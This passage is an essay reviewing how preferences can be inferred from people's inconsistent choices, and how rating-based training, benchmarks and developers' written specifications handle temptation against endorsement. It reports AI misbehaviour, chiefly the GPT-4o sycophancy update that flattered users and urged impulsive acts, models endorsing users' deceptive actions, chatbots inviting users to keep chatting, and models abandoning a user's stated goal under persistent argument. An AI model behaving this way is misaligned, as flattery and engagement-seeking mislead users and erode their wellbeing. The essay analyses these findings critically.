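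An observer who sees only what Ana does at night can't work out $b$, since she might watch because she is impatient or because the videos are very good. The observer can work it out by comparing those choices with ones she makes in advance. Suppose the observer knows what each video is worth to her, perhaps from what she would pay to see it on a free afternoon. At eleven, she stays up for any video worth more than 5. When she has to commit a day ahead, she gives up sleep only for one worth more than 10. So $b$ is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5.

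Her willingness to pay for a lock is also informative. By her own reckoning the day before, the lock turns an evening worth 3 into one worth 5, so she would give up as much as 2 to have it. Someone with $b = 1$ would give up nothing. (The test works in only one direction, because a person who doesn't foresee breaking the plan won't buy a lock either.)

Even Ana's decision to lock her phone away has another possible explanation. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, describe a theory by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer in which people's preferences stay the same, but they choose to have fewer options because it is unpleasant to have a tempting one within reach. On that theory, Ana locks the phone away to spare herself the struggle, yet she would approve of watching on any night when she had it.

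Suppose, though, that the bias model is right and $b$ really is 0.5. Ana's choices still don't show whether the evening Ana undervalues tomorrow by half or the planning Ana counts a pleasure at half its worth until it arrives. Doubling both sides of her comparison at eleven gives 12 against 10 and changes nothing she does. On that scale, the evening Ana sees the true values and the planning Ana makes the mistake. Perhaps people live best in the moment and overthink their plans. Calling $b$ a "bias" means siding with the planner, but nothing in the data justifies that, because both accounts predict the same promises, videos and locks.

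### Accounts of authority

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that what matters is how people regard their own desires. Sider lists the terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A person's will is the desire that produces action. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton.

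If Ana wants to watch videos but would rather act on her desire for sleep, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wishing he didn't act on his craving. If she would rather act on her desire to watch videos, she endorses staying up. This distinction separates temptation from endorsement neatly, and it suits language models because people write sentences like "I wish I didn't want this".

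But a second-order desire is still a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should overrule the first. Ana may wish she didn't want her evenings only because her parents taught her that late risers are lazy. A third-order desire could approve that wish, but it would need approval too. The philosopher Greenspan explains that Frankfurt stops this regress by requiring wholeheartedness, a clear-cut commitment among the higher-order desires. This works for wholehearted people, but Ana may want one desire to win at breakfast and the other at eleven. Frankfurt's account then doesn't settle which desire she endorses.

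Another approach is to ask what Ana would approve of after thinking it over, well informed and rested. The judgment would be her own and wouldn't depend on what time she was asked. But thinking it over can create the preference it is supposed to reveal. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses a language model to guide people through such reflection, treats this as normal: preferences in new situations form during reflection rather than existing beforehand. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with, and that they express different preferences depending on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. Ana might sincerely endorse sleep if a model asked about her work, and just as sincerely endorse the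 evenings if it asked how much of her day belongs to her.

We can also go too far in treating acts a person doesn't endorse as not really their own. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard ties action closely to the principles a person endorses on reflection, and McDonald objects that this leaves too little room for people to be responsible for imprudent acts. Ana, for example, regrets her late nights partly because she thinks she chose them.

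Economists face this problem in practice because they have to say whether a policy makes people better off. Bernheim and Rangel report that it had become standard to judge welfare by the planner's preferences, which in effect sets $b$ to 1. They call their colleagues "somewhat cavalier" about such choices but offer a partial defence. On each of the ninety days before a given Friday, Ana compares 3 with 5 and wants to sleep that night. On the Friday itself, she compares 6 with 5 and changes her mind. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, over a long enough life, almost any reasonable way of combining these daily selves' preferences comes close to the planner's view, because each self disagrees only about its own night and the others outnumber it.

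The proof is sound, but it is one more vote among Ana's selves, and ninety of them will never see the video. One could reasonably give more weight to the self who will see it, and Bernheim and Rangel admit that sceptics still see no reason to ignore short-run preferences altogether.

In later work, Bernheim and Rangel proposed respecting a person's choices wherever they are consistent, then discarding "suspect" ones, made when something impaired the person's attention, reasoning or ability to carry out a plan. If the remaining choices still conflict, the question stays open. Their best example is addiction, where there is evidence that drugs disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. This evidence is about how a choice came about, and they had argued in 2005 that such evidence is needed because choices alone cannot disprove that people prefer what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem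 makes a similar point far more generally. The rule is hard to apply to Ana. She is tired at eleven, which might make her choice to watch suspect, but after five hours' sleep she is tired at breakfast too.

Infante and colleagues think the whole project rests on a picture of a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They invite us to imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it stands at the front of the cafeteria counter. Would SuperReasoner choose the same dessert wherever the cake stood? Nothing about intelligence or memory says that he would. If what he feels like eating depends on what catches his eye, better reasoning has no error to correct. (Self-control might keep him from the cake, but only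 if we have already decided that he shouldn't want it.)

This objection is strong against the claim that every inconsistency hides a consistent preference. It is weaker against the narrower claim that some people sometimes act against what they care about. Bernheim and Rangel are right that without the narrower claim, we could not call an addict's behaviour self-destructive. They also rightly warn that once an authority may overrule people's choices in the name of their "true" interests, it can condemn nearly any way of life, including what people read and whom they love.

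### What clicks hide

Online platforms face this problem with millions of people at once. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl. The paper shows that a well-meaning host can make things worse by refilling it.

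Their model splits a user into an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. Each item it wants is worth $\bar v$ on average, and the time spent on any item could have been worth $W$ elsewhere. But with probability $p$ an item also appeals to system 1, and then the user goes straight on to the next one, whether or not system 2 has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". If the user visits at all, the expected length of a session $T$ and its expected value to system 2 $S$ are

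$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The left-hand term of each formula covers the part of the session that system 2 wants. The right-hand term covers the part after system 2 wants to stop, when each further item subtracts $W$ and adds nothing. If $E[S]$ is negative, system 2 doesn't start a session.

Suppose that Ana's videos are worth 2 each, and that her time is worth 1.

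| What the platform shows | $q$ | $p$ | Videos per session | Value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original videos | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos that interest her for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Videos that are harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Videos that are harder still to stop | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

In both middle rows, the platform records a rise from five videos to eight. Ana is better off in one case, but in the other she has lost more than half of what she used to gain. If the platform keeps making its videos harder to stop watching, her sessions lengthen until $p$ reaches 5/6, where she watches ten videos and gains nothing. Beyond that, she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions always occur exactly where the user's gain is zero. They also point out that this doesn't require greed. A browser plug-in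 working entirely on Ana's behalf would make the same mistake if it judged by how long she watched.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since a gripping video may also be a better one. In a version where value rises with $p$, some moreishness can leave the user better off, but a platform would still aim for sessions longer than what is best for the user.

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that system 2's preferences are a person's "actual" ones, while acknowledging that one could instead describe the person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. If Ana endorses her evenings, the later videos aren't a loss, and the session worth 2 in the table is worth much more. A platform would need other evidence to tell whether she does, such as how she feels while watching and how she is doing a month later.

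*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* collected evidence of that kind about chatbots. In this month-long 2025 experiment, people felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive while talking to a model adjusted to seek a relationship with them than to one adjusted to avoid it. The relationship-seeking model brought no lasting benefit on measures such as loneliness, depression and general wellbeing, and people stayed attached even as they enjoyed the conversations less. That pattern looks more like temptation than endorsement, and a record of how often people came back would not have shown it.

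Chatbots also write messages that can tempt people to keep chatting. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that models may give acceptable health information and encourage healthy coping, but passed only 1.7% of the time when tested on avoiding messages that might invite the user to continue or come back. If Ana asks such a model at midnight how to get to bed earlier, it may give her good advice and then offer to tell her more.

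### Tests that side with the plan

The closest existing test of advice about temptation is GoalPref-Bench, from Kelley and Riedl's *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026). In each of its 250 scenarios, a person's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. For example, a person wants to avoid injury but strongly prefers extreme workouts. One copy of a large Qwen model defended the goal, while another copy played the person and argued for the preference over ten rounds. After each round, a smaller OpenAI model judged whether the defender still supported the goal.

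The defender sided with the immediate preference more often as the rounds went on. In the statistical model, each round multiplied the odds of this by about 1.4 (an increase of 0.35 in the log-odds). At that rate, a defender that sided with the preference 5% of the time in round one would do so about 55% of the time in round ten. Telling the defender about the person's age, job and personality made no difference on its own. When the person also used those details in the arguments, as in "someone with my job needs this", the odds of the defender siding with the preference were about 4.6 times as high as with generic arguments.

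Models' habit of agreeing with users probably explains some of this. But Kelley and Riedl wrote the long-term goal into each scenario as the person's *genuine* objective, so the defender was right only if it kept defending that goal. Suppose Ana spends ten rounds explaining that her evenings are the only time she has to herself. A friend who changed their mind might have learned something, but this test would count the change as a failure. The arguments also came from a model instructed to keep disagreeing, whatever the reply.

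In a different part of the study, personal details made models more independent. Kelley and Riedl took 250 requests for advice from Reddit and compared nine models' replies with and without a description of the person. The reply written with the description was more accepting of the person's framing of the problem in only 27% of comparisons. So the same kind of information made models more likely to question how a person saw a problem, but also more likely to give up their goal when the person used that information in an argument. Neither result shows whether the models changed their responses for good reasons.

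*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a scoring guide that favors the planner even more strongly. It covers questions in which one option is satisfying now and the other is better in the long run. A reply that clearly recommends the long-term option scores 0, meaning fully aligned, one that presents both sides without a recommendation scores 50, and an enthusiastic reply such as "you deserve it" scores 100. This makes sense because the guide applies only where the long-term option is clearly better. But in Ana's case it is unclear whether it is better, and a model that asked what the evenings gave her before recommending anything would score around 50.

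*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for people's wellbeing, likewise defines wellbeing by how people function over longer periods. It concedes that people disagree about whether pleasure in the moment should be the ultimate aim.

### How models weigh now against later

A model's own patience may matter if it affects how the model interprets other people's. GPT-4o's choices between gambles were close to its predictions of what people would choose, and something similar could be true of its choices between sooner and later rewards.

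*Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or some multiple of it after a number of months, and found the amount at which each model was indifferent. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, the shape usually associated with human impatience, and the curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. But *Sparks of Rationality*, using smaller sums, found that the choices of most models it tested followed no orderly pattern, even though a longer wait should make the later option less attractive and a bigger reward should make it more attractive. *EconEvals* (2025) is closer to a helper's situation because it tells the model to choose for a user between $100 now and another sum later. It repeats each question 20 times and reverses the order of the options in half of them. The model isn't told whether the user is saving for a house or has rent due tomorrow, so the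 resulting interest rate describes the model's default.

The most detailed study, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), looks inside a small model. In it, Qwen models answered a standard questionnaire about taking money now or later, and their discount rates were three to eight times lower than people's. Under the hyperbolic formula, $100 in a month is worth about $72 today at the human rate of 0.013 a day, and about $89 at 0.004, which is within the models' range. Asking the models to reason first made the 4-billion-parameter version more biased towards the present and the 8-billion-parameter version more patient.

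Simple classifiers applied to the smaller model's internal activity could identify, with up to 99% accuracy, whether the model was leaning towards the short-term or the long-term option. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also raised the odds of the long-term answer about 3.4-fold by adding a chosen pattern to the activity in one layer. Doing this in the layer where the preference was easiest to detect had only a weak effect.

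The model also handled deadlines badly. It had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, for someone who would judge the result within one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger one about half the time, apparently because of the order in which the options appeared. The leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 95 to 100% of these choices right.

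A helper that values tomorrow almost as much as tonight, and assumes that Ana does too, wouldn't expect her to spend her nights watching videos, so it may be too quick to conclude that she gave in to temptation. Nobody has shown that models reason this way, but they may not adapt fully to individuals. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when a prompt told them to look to the future, but only partly adjusted their choices to who the person was and where they lived.

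A discount rate also doesn't show whether a person endorses their own desires, which was Frankfurt's concern. Two people can have the same $b$ even if one is ashamed of it and the other is content.

### An experiment that would separate the three

No published study seems to test error, temptation and endorsement side by side. The advice tests include only conflicts in which the plan is right by definition, so a model that always recommended the plan would get a perfect score. A test of whether a model can distinguish the three would have to keep the behaviour the same and vary whether error, temptation or endorsement explains it.

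A researcher could write a few hundred stories like Ana's, each with the same promise, late nights and complaint at breakfast, and vary one other detail. In the error version, she thinks each episode lasts twenty minutes when it lasts fifty. In the temptation version, she knows the time, has twice paid for a lock, and is relieved on the nights when it works. In the endorsement version, she turned down a free lock, and she defends her evenings even on holiday, when she has slept well. A fourth version would leave the detail out, so the best answer would be that the story doesn't contain enough information to tell. The model would name the most likely reading and how confident it was. The researcher would then have it choose between a clock, a lock and a question to Ana, because models don't always act on their judgments.

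Some stories should involve a plan that the person doesn't really endorse. For example, Ben resolves every week to spend Saturday working, plays with his children instead, and feels guilty on Monday. He got the resolution from a boss he no longer respects. A model that says Ben gave in to temptation has probably learned to prefer work and sleep to pleasure rather than to recognise what a person endorses.

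A story's author decides the answer, so the experiment also needs real people who go to bed late. They would record their nights and say what they thought of them at breakfast, in the afternoon and at eleven at night. The researcher would then randomly give each person a clock, a lock or nothing, and ask a month later whether they wanted to keep it. Error is the easiest cause to identify, since people who had misjudged the time should go to bed earlier once they can see it. To test whether the model can tell temptation from a choice the person endorses, the researcher should score it separately against the morning answers, the evening answers and those from a month later. If the model does well against the morning answers and badly against the evening ones, it has learned to favor the person's morning judgment, and someone still has to decide whether it should.

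## Does training on human ratings bring the problem back?

When developers train a model on people's ratings of its replies, they already favour one of a person's moods over another, often without meaning to. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot at 11 p.m. whether one more episode would be so bad. The chatbot could tell her to enjoy it or ask what time she had planned to be asleep. A rater who likes encouragement may pick the first reply, even if they would be grateful for the second one the next morning. The rater is therefore another inconsistent demonstrator, and we learn even less about them from a click on the better reply than we learn about Ana from her evenings.

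### How ratings become rewards

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives every reply a number. They then adjust the language model so that it produces replies with higher numbers. The reward model relies on the Boltzmann rule, which for two replies $A$ and $B$ becomes

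$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically fix one $\beta$ for all raters and questions. That amounts to assuming that every rating is equally reliable and that raters who pick the worse reply do so at random.

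Suppose three quarters of raters prefer the reply that tells Ana to enjoy the episode. With $\beta = 1$, that reply's reward is higher by $\ln 3$, about 1.1. As with Ana's nights, a different fixed $\beta$ would rescale the difference but couldn't reverse it. So if most raters made the same mistake, the reward model learns it as something people value.

The last stage of training can then turn a majority into near unanimity. In its standard form, it maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number $\lambda$, for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives reply $y$, the best possible result is

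$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

If the starting model gives the two replies equally often and $\lambda$ is 0.25, a reward difference of $\ln 3$ produces odds of $3^4$, or 81 to 1. The tuned model produces the reply telling Ana to enjoy the episode about 99% of the time, although a quarter of the raters preferred the other reply. The arithmetic is the same as for a vote among writers at a temperature of 0.25. Training can therefore make a bias that most raters share much stronger.

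### Raw and tuned models

Some of what Armstrong attributes to training on text may come from ratings. A commenter on the Kasparov prompts in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* got sensible answers from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, and scattered answers from the original GPT-3. The commenter noted that OpenAI hadn't published the details of the tuning and could have chosen different raters or instructions. If those choices affect the answers, part of what looked like common human judgement came from OpenAI's decisions about a product.

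A milder explanation is that tuning may have taught GPT-3 to answer questions, while the content of its answers still came from the pretraining text. A pretrained model continues a piece of text, so it might follow a question about Kasparov with an answer, nine more quiz questions or a short story. The original GPT-3 could have learned what people assume about a parent playing chess with a child without being disposed to answer the question. This explanation seems more likely for Kasparov, since probably few raters had judged replies about losing to one's daughter on purpose. It is less reassuring for Ana, because writers disagree about people like her. A model that has learned all their opinions still has to answer from someone's point of view, and tuning can influence whose.

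The comment is weak evidence. It reports one person's informal trial, and OpenAI had built text-davinci-003 on a newer pretrained model, so the ratings weren't the only difference. Comparisons that start from the same pretrained model, such as those by Cheung and colleagues, Reblitz-Richardson, and Itzhak and colleagues, are more informative.

These results are consistent with a model learning a range of possible judgements in pretraining, and post-training strongly affecting which of them it makes. But post-training includes worked examples and written principles as well as ratings, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the ratings.

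### When people like the wrong reply

The best-known failure of training on human ratings is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it pleased people at the expense of helping them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

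OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. These reflect whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback had probably made matters worse.

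An invented example shows how adding a signal can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal gives the encouraging reply 0.2 and the question about bedtime 0.8, while users' thumbs give them 0.9 and 0.5. If the thumbs have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1 - w$, the two replies score $0.2 + 0.7w$ and $0.8 - 0.3w$. The question about bedtime wins while $w$ is below 0.6, and the encouraging reply wins above it. Raising $w$ above 0.6 therefore makes the model side with Ana's evening self, even if nobody decided that it should.

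Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

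The episode is good evidence that momentary approval can mislead a developer, though it isn't a clean experiment. OpenAI didn't publish separate tests of each change, and it didn't report asking the users who had liked the new version whether they still did. The account therefore shows a conflict between what users approved of and what OpenAI thought was good for them, but not what the users themselves would have endorsed a month later.

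Research on ratings makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a way of looking better without being better, by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate replies.

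In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

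A developer who followed those ratings would train the model to do more of what made people less willing to reconcile. That isn't necessarily harmful, because some participants may have been right and had good reason not to apologise. But a model that gives the same support to people who describe deceiving someone isn't distinguishing those who were right from those who were wrong, and participants didn't rate it lower for that.

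Sycophancy may also change the rater's views. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* warns that long conversations with an agreeable model can become feedback loops, in which the model keeps confirming the views a person brought to it. If Ana hears every night that she has earned another episode, she may come to believe it. Her later ratings would then favour the encouraging reply more strongly, and she could tell a developer who asked about her long-term satisfaction that she was satisfied. Waiting for a more considered opinion helps only if the model hasn't shaped that opinion in the meantime.

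OpenAI has since relied more on experts where the stakes are high. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, and introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance. After the resulting update, there were 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI and its advisers set that standard, so they now decide what counts as a good reply, rather than the person in the conversation. That is probably right in a crisis, but more debatable for everyday choices such as staying up late.

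Flattery in ordinary conversation has been harder to remove. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a change to GPT-6 on 29 October 2026, a year and a half after the GPT-4o update, meant to make its replies more concise and less flattering. The change applied to people using ChatGPT free, on the Go plan or without signing in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the fallback model that takes over when they reach their message limits.

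### Lowering the weight of biased ratings

If the trouble is that one $\beta$ covers every rating, a developer could try giving each rating its own. Others had already let $\beta$ depend on the rater's expertise or on how hard the question was. Horter and colleagues make it depend on the answer the rater chose. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rating then gets

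$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

$\beta_{\text{new}}$ is one half when $D$ equals the threshold $\theta$, and $k$ sets how sharply it drops as $D$ increases past that point. In the main experiment, $k$ was 30 and $\theta$ was 0.40. If the language model assigns a 50% probability to a choice being biased, $D$ is 0.5, the exponent is $-30 \times (0.40 - 0.5) = 3$, and $\beta_{\text{new}}$ is about 0.05. If $D$ is 0.3, $\beta_{\text{new}}$ is about 0.95.

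Horter and colleagues illustrate the idea with a famous question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three raters choose the feminist bank teller, each with a $D$ of 0.5, and one chooses the bank teller, with a $D$ of 0.3. When training starts from equal rewards, each rating's initial effect is proportional to its $\beta$, so the three mistaken ratings have a combined weight of 0.15, against 0.95 for the fourth. Fitting the formula to all four ratings gives the correct answer a reward about 2.5 higher than the mistaken one, whereas with $\beta$ fixed at 1 it would be about 1.1 lower.

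The experiments used two collections of questions designed to provoke known biases. The larger one, CogBias, contributed about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to two options, one that was correct or least biased and one that was typical of the bias. They then generated ratings that favoured the biased option three times out of four, and used them to train reward models and then to tune Mistral-7B, a small open model.

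Before tuning, Mistral-7B chose the better option 42.4% of the time. After tuning with the adjusted $\beta$, it did so 67.6% of the time. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, it managed only about 1.8%. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better, as the formula would lead us to expect, and neither did values assigned at random. The results also depended on how biased the ratings were:

| Ratings for the better option : ratings for the biased one | Better option chosen, β fixed at 1 | Better option chosen, β adjusted |
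|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 : 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A coin toss would score 50%, so 67.6% is a moderate success and 1.8% is far worse than chance. A quarter of the ratings were right, but the model tuned on them with a fixed $\beta$ was right only 1.8% of the time. This is the same exaggeration of a majority as in the 81-to-1 example.

There were also gains with another model and another set of questions. Qwen3-8B, also a small open model, rose from 45.8% to 60.0%. On BRU, a smaller collection of 205 questions, Mistral-7B reached 49.2% with the adjusted $\beta$ and about 10% without it. Its lead there over the untuned model, 8.3 percentage points on 21 test questions, could be due to chance. The version trained on BRU also did somewhat better than the untuned model on anchoring questions from CogBias, scoring 44.3% against 37.7%. Tuning on CogBias had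 no clear effect on a general test of truthfulness.

Another test on BRU shows that the language model acting as judge has to identify which answer is the mistake, not just which questions tend to provoke bias. When $\beta$ depended only on whether the question tended to provoke bias, the tuned model scored 9.4%, no better than with a fixed $\beta$. When $\beta$ depended on whether the chosen answer was biased, the model scored 54.6%. The type of question isn't enough because a rater who avoids the trick gives especially useful information. To identify the mistake, the judge has to supply a normative assumption.

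The method therefore helped more when the judge was more accurate. Across the biases in CogBias, the correlation between the judge's accuracy and the improvement over a fixed $\beta$ was 0.84. Results improved by over 80 percentage points on all 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four where its accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores and calculated that the new weights would still do more good than harm if the judge's accuracy were as low as 57%. They didn't train new models on those noisier weights.

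Horter and colleagues expect language models to make good judges because they can learn from text to recognise a bias even if they don't learn to avoid it. This applies Armstrong's argument to raters, and the experiment gives it some support. Mistral-7B usually chose the worse option itself, but a version tuned to follow instructions picked out the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time on CogBias.

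However, that figure depended on human help. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each of 29 biases, 580 in all, to check which way the judge's scores pointed. Where the judge consistently rated the unbiased answer as biased, they reversed its scores. A judge that is reliably wrong is very useful once somebody knows it, but its scores alone don't reveal this. Armstrong and Mindermann's negated planner and reward function pose the same difficulty, and here people who had the right answers were needed to resolve it. Horter and colleagues also chose $k$ and $\theta$ by testing which values best separated the correct answers from the biased ones. Their statement that the system avoided biases without "privileged information about the bias" is therefore hard to accept.

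Better judges may need less of this help. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking judged 98% of the BRU pairs correctly and needed no reversals. But the BRU questions cover textbook errors with agreed answers, such as the gambler's fallacy and neglect of sample size, which a capable model has probably read about many times. The raters were also simulated, so the experiment didn't test whether a judge can spot bias in the mixed and often unexplained preferences of real people.

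Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that bias may hide. Infante and colleagues reject this assumption because it imagines a rational agent inside each of us. The assumption causes the most trouble where no textbook gives the answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the worry, asking what it means to recover someone's true preference when it isn't the one the person chose or expressed. They see a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide what that preference is. They reply that they reinterpret ratings only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally, and that a model shouldn't pass those biases on to users who may trust it too readily.

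The reply works well for Linda. Nearly everyone who follows the explanation withdraws their answer, so overruling the first response respects what they come to think. It works less well for some other tendencies that Horter and colleagues say distort people's preferences, such as favouring immediate rewards over delayed ones. Many experiments show that people do this, but they don't show that Ana's evening is worth less than she thinks it is at eleven. If a judge gave a $D$ of 0.5 to every rating in favour of the encouraging reply, a rater who sincerely defends late evenings would count about a twentieth as much as one who prefers early nights. This would break the tie in favour of the planner and leave no trace of the disagreement in the reward model.

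### Writing the tie-breaks down

Besides collecting ratings, the largest companies publish long documents about how their models should behave and use them in training. This at least lets other people read some of the normative assumptions and object to them.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. Claude is meant to consider what a person immediately wants, the goals behind the request and the unstated standards a good answer should meet. It is also meant to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, while giving weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. So the document includes both considerations that conflict in Ana's case. It doesn't rank one above the other, because Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate Claude's judgement and keeps strict rules for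 cases where mistakes would be very harmful.

Askell and colleagues are more definite about reliance. They say people may rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. If the person has said that they want to improve their skills, the same help may not be in their interest. Claude can give emotional support to someone who turns to it for that, but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support too. This standard ranks what people would endorse on reflection above what they do in the moment, as several philosophical accounts of endorsement do. Claude also has to predict what they would endorse, because they usually haven't done the reflecting.

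To help with that prediction, Askell and colleagues say Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about treating people well, rather than impose its own idea of what is good for someone. For example, they write that we often regard flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they improve our lives, not because we feel compelled to. They also expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default, because it learned from human text.

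The constitution therefore relies openly on the source that Armstrong had in mind. Its examples rule out the worst replies to Ana, such as a lecture about sleep or compliments meant to keep her talking. They help less with the remaining choice, because encouraging her to watch another episode may enable an unhealthy pattern, while telling her to go to bed may be paternalistic. Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assuming too much about what people "really" want, and tell it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

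OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms. This part of the Spec relies most plainly on common human wisdom, because OpenAI can't list every such norm and has to count on its models having learned them.

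*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage closest to Ana's case. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that aims for immediate approval fails people in situations they didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI tells GPT to consider how people might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, before someone sends an angry email, GPT can mention that they might later regret it. But it must not treat its guess about what people would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

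This rule stops a model from overruling an explicit preference because it has inferred a better one, which is what Horter and colleagues worry about. GPT can use everything it learned from human text about angry emails to judge when a warning is worthwhile, and a bad guess only annoys the person for a moment. Anthropic's constitution allows much the same approach, but it puts more weight on a person's long-term flourishing and on the character of the model giving the advice. Mowshowitz draws a similar contrast, describing the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with virtue.

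Written rules also don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the sycophantic GPT-4o as a model that departed from its developer's specification, since the Model Spec at the time already included an instruction not to flatter. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the 2026 version (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), and Askell and colleagues say something similar about Claude.

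Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Spec is that many of its added examples have answers that nearly everyone would accept for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. The angry email example seems open to this criticism, because most people agree that it is wise to wait before sending one. Suppose instead that Ana tells a chatbot over breakfast to refuse if she asks for something to watch after eleven at night. At a quarter past eleven she asks anyway, and says she has thought it over and changed her mind. Respecting her decisions doesn't tell the model what to do, because it has to choose between the one she made at breakfast and the one she made that night. It can remind her of what she said at breakfast and ask whether she is sure, but her answer will still reflect what she wants at a quarter past eleven.

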